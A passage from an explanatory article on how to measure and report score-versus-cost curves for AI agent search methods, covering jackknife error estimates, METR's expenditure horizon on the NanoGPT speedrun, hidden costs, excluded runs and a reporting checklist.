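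The lead at $20 is uncertain too. Without the run that scored 75, B's expected best of four drops from 71 to 67. The *jackknife* turns this idea into a standard error by leaving out each run in turn. If $\theta_j$ is the estimate without run $j$, $\bar\theta$ is the average of these estimates and $L$ is the number of runs, then

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{L-1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(\theta_j-\bar\theta)^2}.$$

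This gives a standard error of 4.4 points for B at $20 and 1.4 for A. B's 7-point lead has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so B is probably better at this budget, but chance could explain the difference.

### Ways to summarise the curve

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, proposed a way to compare agents with human researchers at equal cost. In a second post, METR reviews the alternatives. All of them start from a curve $s(x)$, the score reached after spending $x$. The table applies four of them to the two methods.

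| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $20 | $s(20)$ | 64 | 71 |
| Spending needed to score 65 | Smallest $x$ with $s(x)\ge65$ | $40 | $10 |
| Gain from doubling $20 | $s(40)-s(20)$ | 2 | 4 |
| Score net of cost, at $1 per point | $\max_x\,[s(x)-x]$ | 44 | 55 |

The score at a fixed budget is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the curve is still rising, and the ranking may change at a different budget. Comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score shows how much cheaper one method is, but the answer depends on the target score. B needs $20 to reach 70, and A never reaches it in the recorded runs, so a cost ratio can't be calculated for that target.

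The gain from doubling the budget doesn't show how high the score is, and a poor method can improve quickly. A single figure for that gain can describe the whole curve only if every doubling adds the same amount. B's gains shrink with successive doublings from $5, from 7.5 points to 6 and then 4.

Calculating a score net of cost requires deciding how many dollars a point is worth. If a point is worth $1, the user should stop after two runs of B, because a third would add only 3.75 points for $5. At $10 per point, all eight runs would be worthwhile. The formula in the table values every point equally, but METR notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

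Another common summary is the *area under the curve*, which adds up the score over a range of budgets. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average score. Suppose one method scores 60 at every budget, while another scores 40 below $10 and 70 above. From zero to $20, the first has the higher average, 60 against 55. The ranking changes once the upper limit passes $30, and at $40 the second method leads with 62.5. On a logarithmic axis starting at $1, the first method would lead at both limits, because budgets below $10 take up more of the axis.

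*AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) used this area to compare systems in which several models work together. On HumanEval, its own system scored higher than the rival G-Designer at budgets of $0.03, $0.04 and $0.12. G-Designer was slightly ahead at $0.60 and had the larger area, 1.885 against 1.880. Areas of this size imply a range of about $2, so the three budgets at which AgentBalance led were all in the lowest 6% of the range. The paper also added the most expensive result of a common base system to the end of every curve, so part of each method's area comes from a result that the method didn't produce.

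### Agents and researchers on the same budget

METR's own measure, the *expenditure horizon*, is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human with the same money:

$$\sup\{x\ge0:\ s_{\text{agent}}(x)\ge s_{\text{human}}(x)\}.$$

The horizon is a workable measure when agents lead at low budgets and fall behind at high ones, as METR says they usually do at present. An agent that leads at every budget has no finite horizon.

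METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Two contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model estimated the hours spent on the other contributions. Its estimates, scaled up to match the two contributors' own, gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

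Six models then had one run each, with up to $10,000 and five days to speed up the training program. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only model fees would have missed most of the spending. When the team re-tested the programs, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

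The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the assumed human cost makes Opus's horizon 120 times as long, and at the lowest assumed cost GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of Opus. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on each run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent's curve would have stayed flat beyond that limit.

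The human estimate leaves out GPU time and most background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. Both omissions make human work look cheaper and so shorten the agents' horizons. But the horizons also count each agent's full speed-up, which lengthens them. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

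METR ran each model only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference between models is luck. Its error bands cover only the noise in measuring each program. The models are also dated, since the study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes, and newer models have appeared since.

A small change in cost can also make a horizon jump. Suppose people need $2,500 per 1% improvement, and an agent reaches 0.8% after spending $500 and 1.2% after spending $3,000 in total. Its horizon is $3,000, where both sides reach 1.2%. If the agent needed $3,100 to reach 1.2%, people would get there first, and the horizon would fall to $2,000, which is what people need to spend to reach 0.8%. METR also defines a *cost saving*, the largest difference between what people and the agent would spend on the same result. It is $1,500 in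 both cases, because the agent's first $500 replaces $2,000 of human work.

### Costs outside the $20

The comparison of A and B so far counts only finished runs and model fees. If every run also needs $5 of processor time for the evaluator, A costs $25 per run and B costs $10. A user with $25 can then buy one run of A or two of B, and B's lead shrinks from 7 points to 1. Leaving evaluator time aside, if B's runs overshoot their cap and cost $5.50 each, only three fit into $20, and their expected best is 68.8.

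Discarding crashed runs can also hide spending and inflate a method's scores. Suppose the team started ten runs of B and deleted two that crashed after spending their $5. Users would presumably run into the same crashes. If a crashed run scores zero, B's average falls from 57.5 to 46, and its expected best of four falls from 71 to 69.

Some exclusions are justified. Kapoor and colleagues discarded results that had cost about $1,000 after finding that an agent's worked examples included questions from the test. Their main analysis also covers only 142 of 186 runs, because the others belonged to comparisons they had not completed. Such exclusions do little harm if the reason is unrelated to the score and the paper reports how many results it excluded.

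Technical failures are harder to classify. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and does not publish results affected by persistent failures. ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong. The first rule is better for measuring a model's ability, and the second is closer to what a user would have received. Methods tested under different rules shouldn't be compared with each other.

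Tuning a prompt uses budget just as tuning a stopping rule does. If the team tried six prompts for B, with four runs each, the tuning cost $120. For a user with a single problem, the full cost of B is then $140, enough for seven runs of A. If tuning costs $T$, the result serves $m$ problems, and each problem has a search budget of $x$, the cost per problem is

$$\frac{T}{m}+x.$$

Spread over 100 problems, the tuning adds only $1.20 to the cost of each. Both methods should still have the same tuning allowance, because the extra prompts may have improved B more than its search procedure did.

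### A short reporting list

A comparison between search loops should state:

- the unit of the budget, and the price list with its date;
- the cap on each run, any overshoot, and the rule for scoring unfinished runs;
- the number of runs started, finished and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion and the money spent on it;
- the tuning cost of each method, and the number of problems that share it;
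- the cost of the evaluator, including any re-testing of the winner;
- the score at every budget, along with the score and cost of each run;
- the uncertainty across whole runs, and the number of runs behind each figure.

Most of this costs almost nothing if the software keeps a log. The exception is the last item, which requires repeated runs.

### When repetition is too expensive

A small laboratory can afford to repeat an experiment by choosing a cheaper model. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared five ways of running an agent on three benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, three times each. The comparison used about 400 million tokens, which would cost about $200 at an illustrative price of 50 cents per million. The paper reports the standard deviation between runs, the tokens per question and the tokens per correct answer.

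The repeated runs were useful on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. A majority vote over three attempts scored 63.3%, while a single attempt scored 62.2% using about a third of the tokens. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 4.1 points, so the difference could easily be noise. With one run each, either method could have appeared to win clearly.

Two of the study's shortcuts make results look better than a user could expect to get. One method kept retrying until its answer matched the correct one, and Simhadri warns that this makes both its accuracy and its cost optimistic. The study also calculated its budget curves from the logs by counting the cheapest questions first. Nobody knows that order in advance, so the curves overstate what a small budget can achieve.

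If there is money for only a few more runs, it should go to the method whose result is most uncertain. In the example with A and B, another $100 would buy five runs of A or twenty of B. Five more runs of A would reduce the standard error of the lead only from 4.6 points to about 4.5, while twenty more of B would reduce it to about 2.7, if they varied as much as B's first eight.

One run on each of 100 tasks gives a better estimate of a benchmark average than five runs on each of 20, but comparing budgets still requires repeated runs on some of the tasks.

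Laboratories can also share the expense by publishing their logs, so that others can add runs to the same pool. This works only if the model stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name the day that version came out. Runs from before and after that day should not be pooled.
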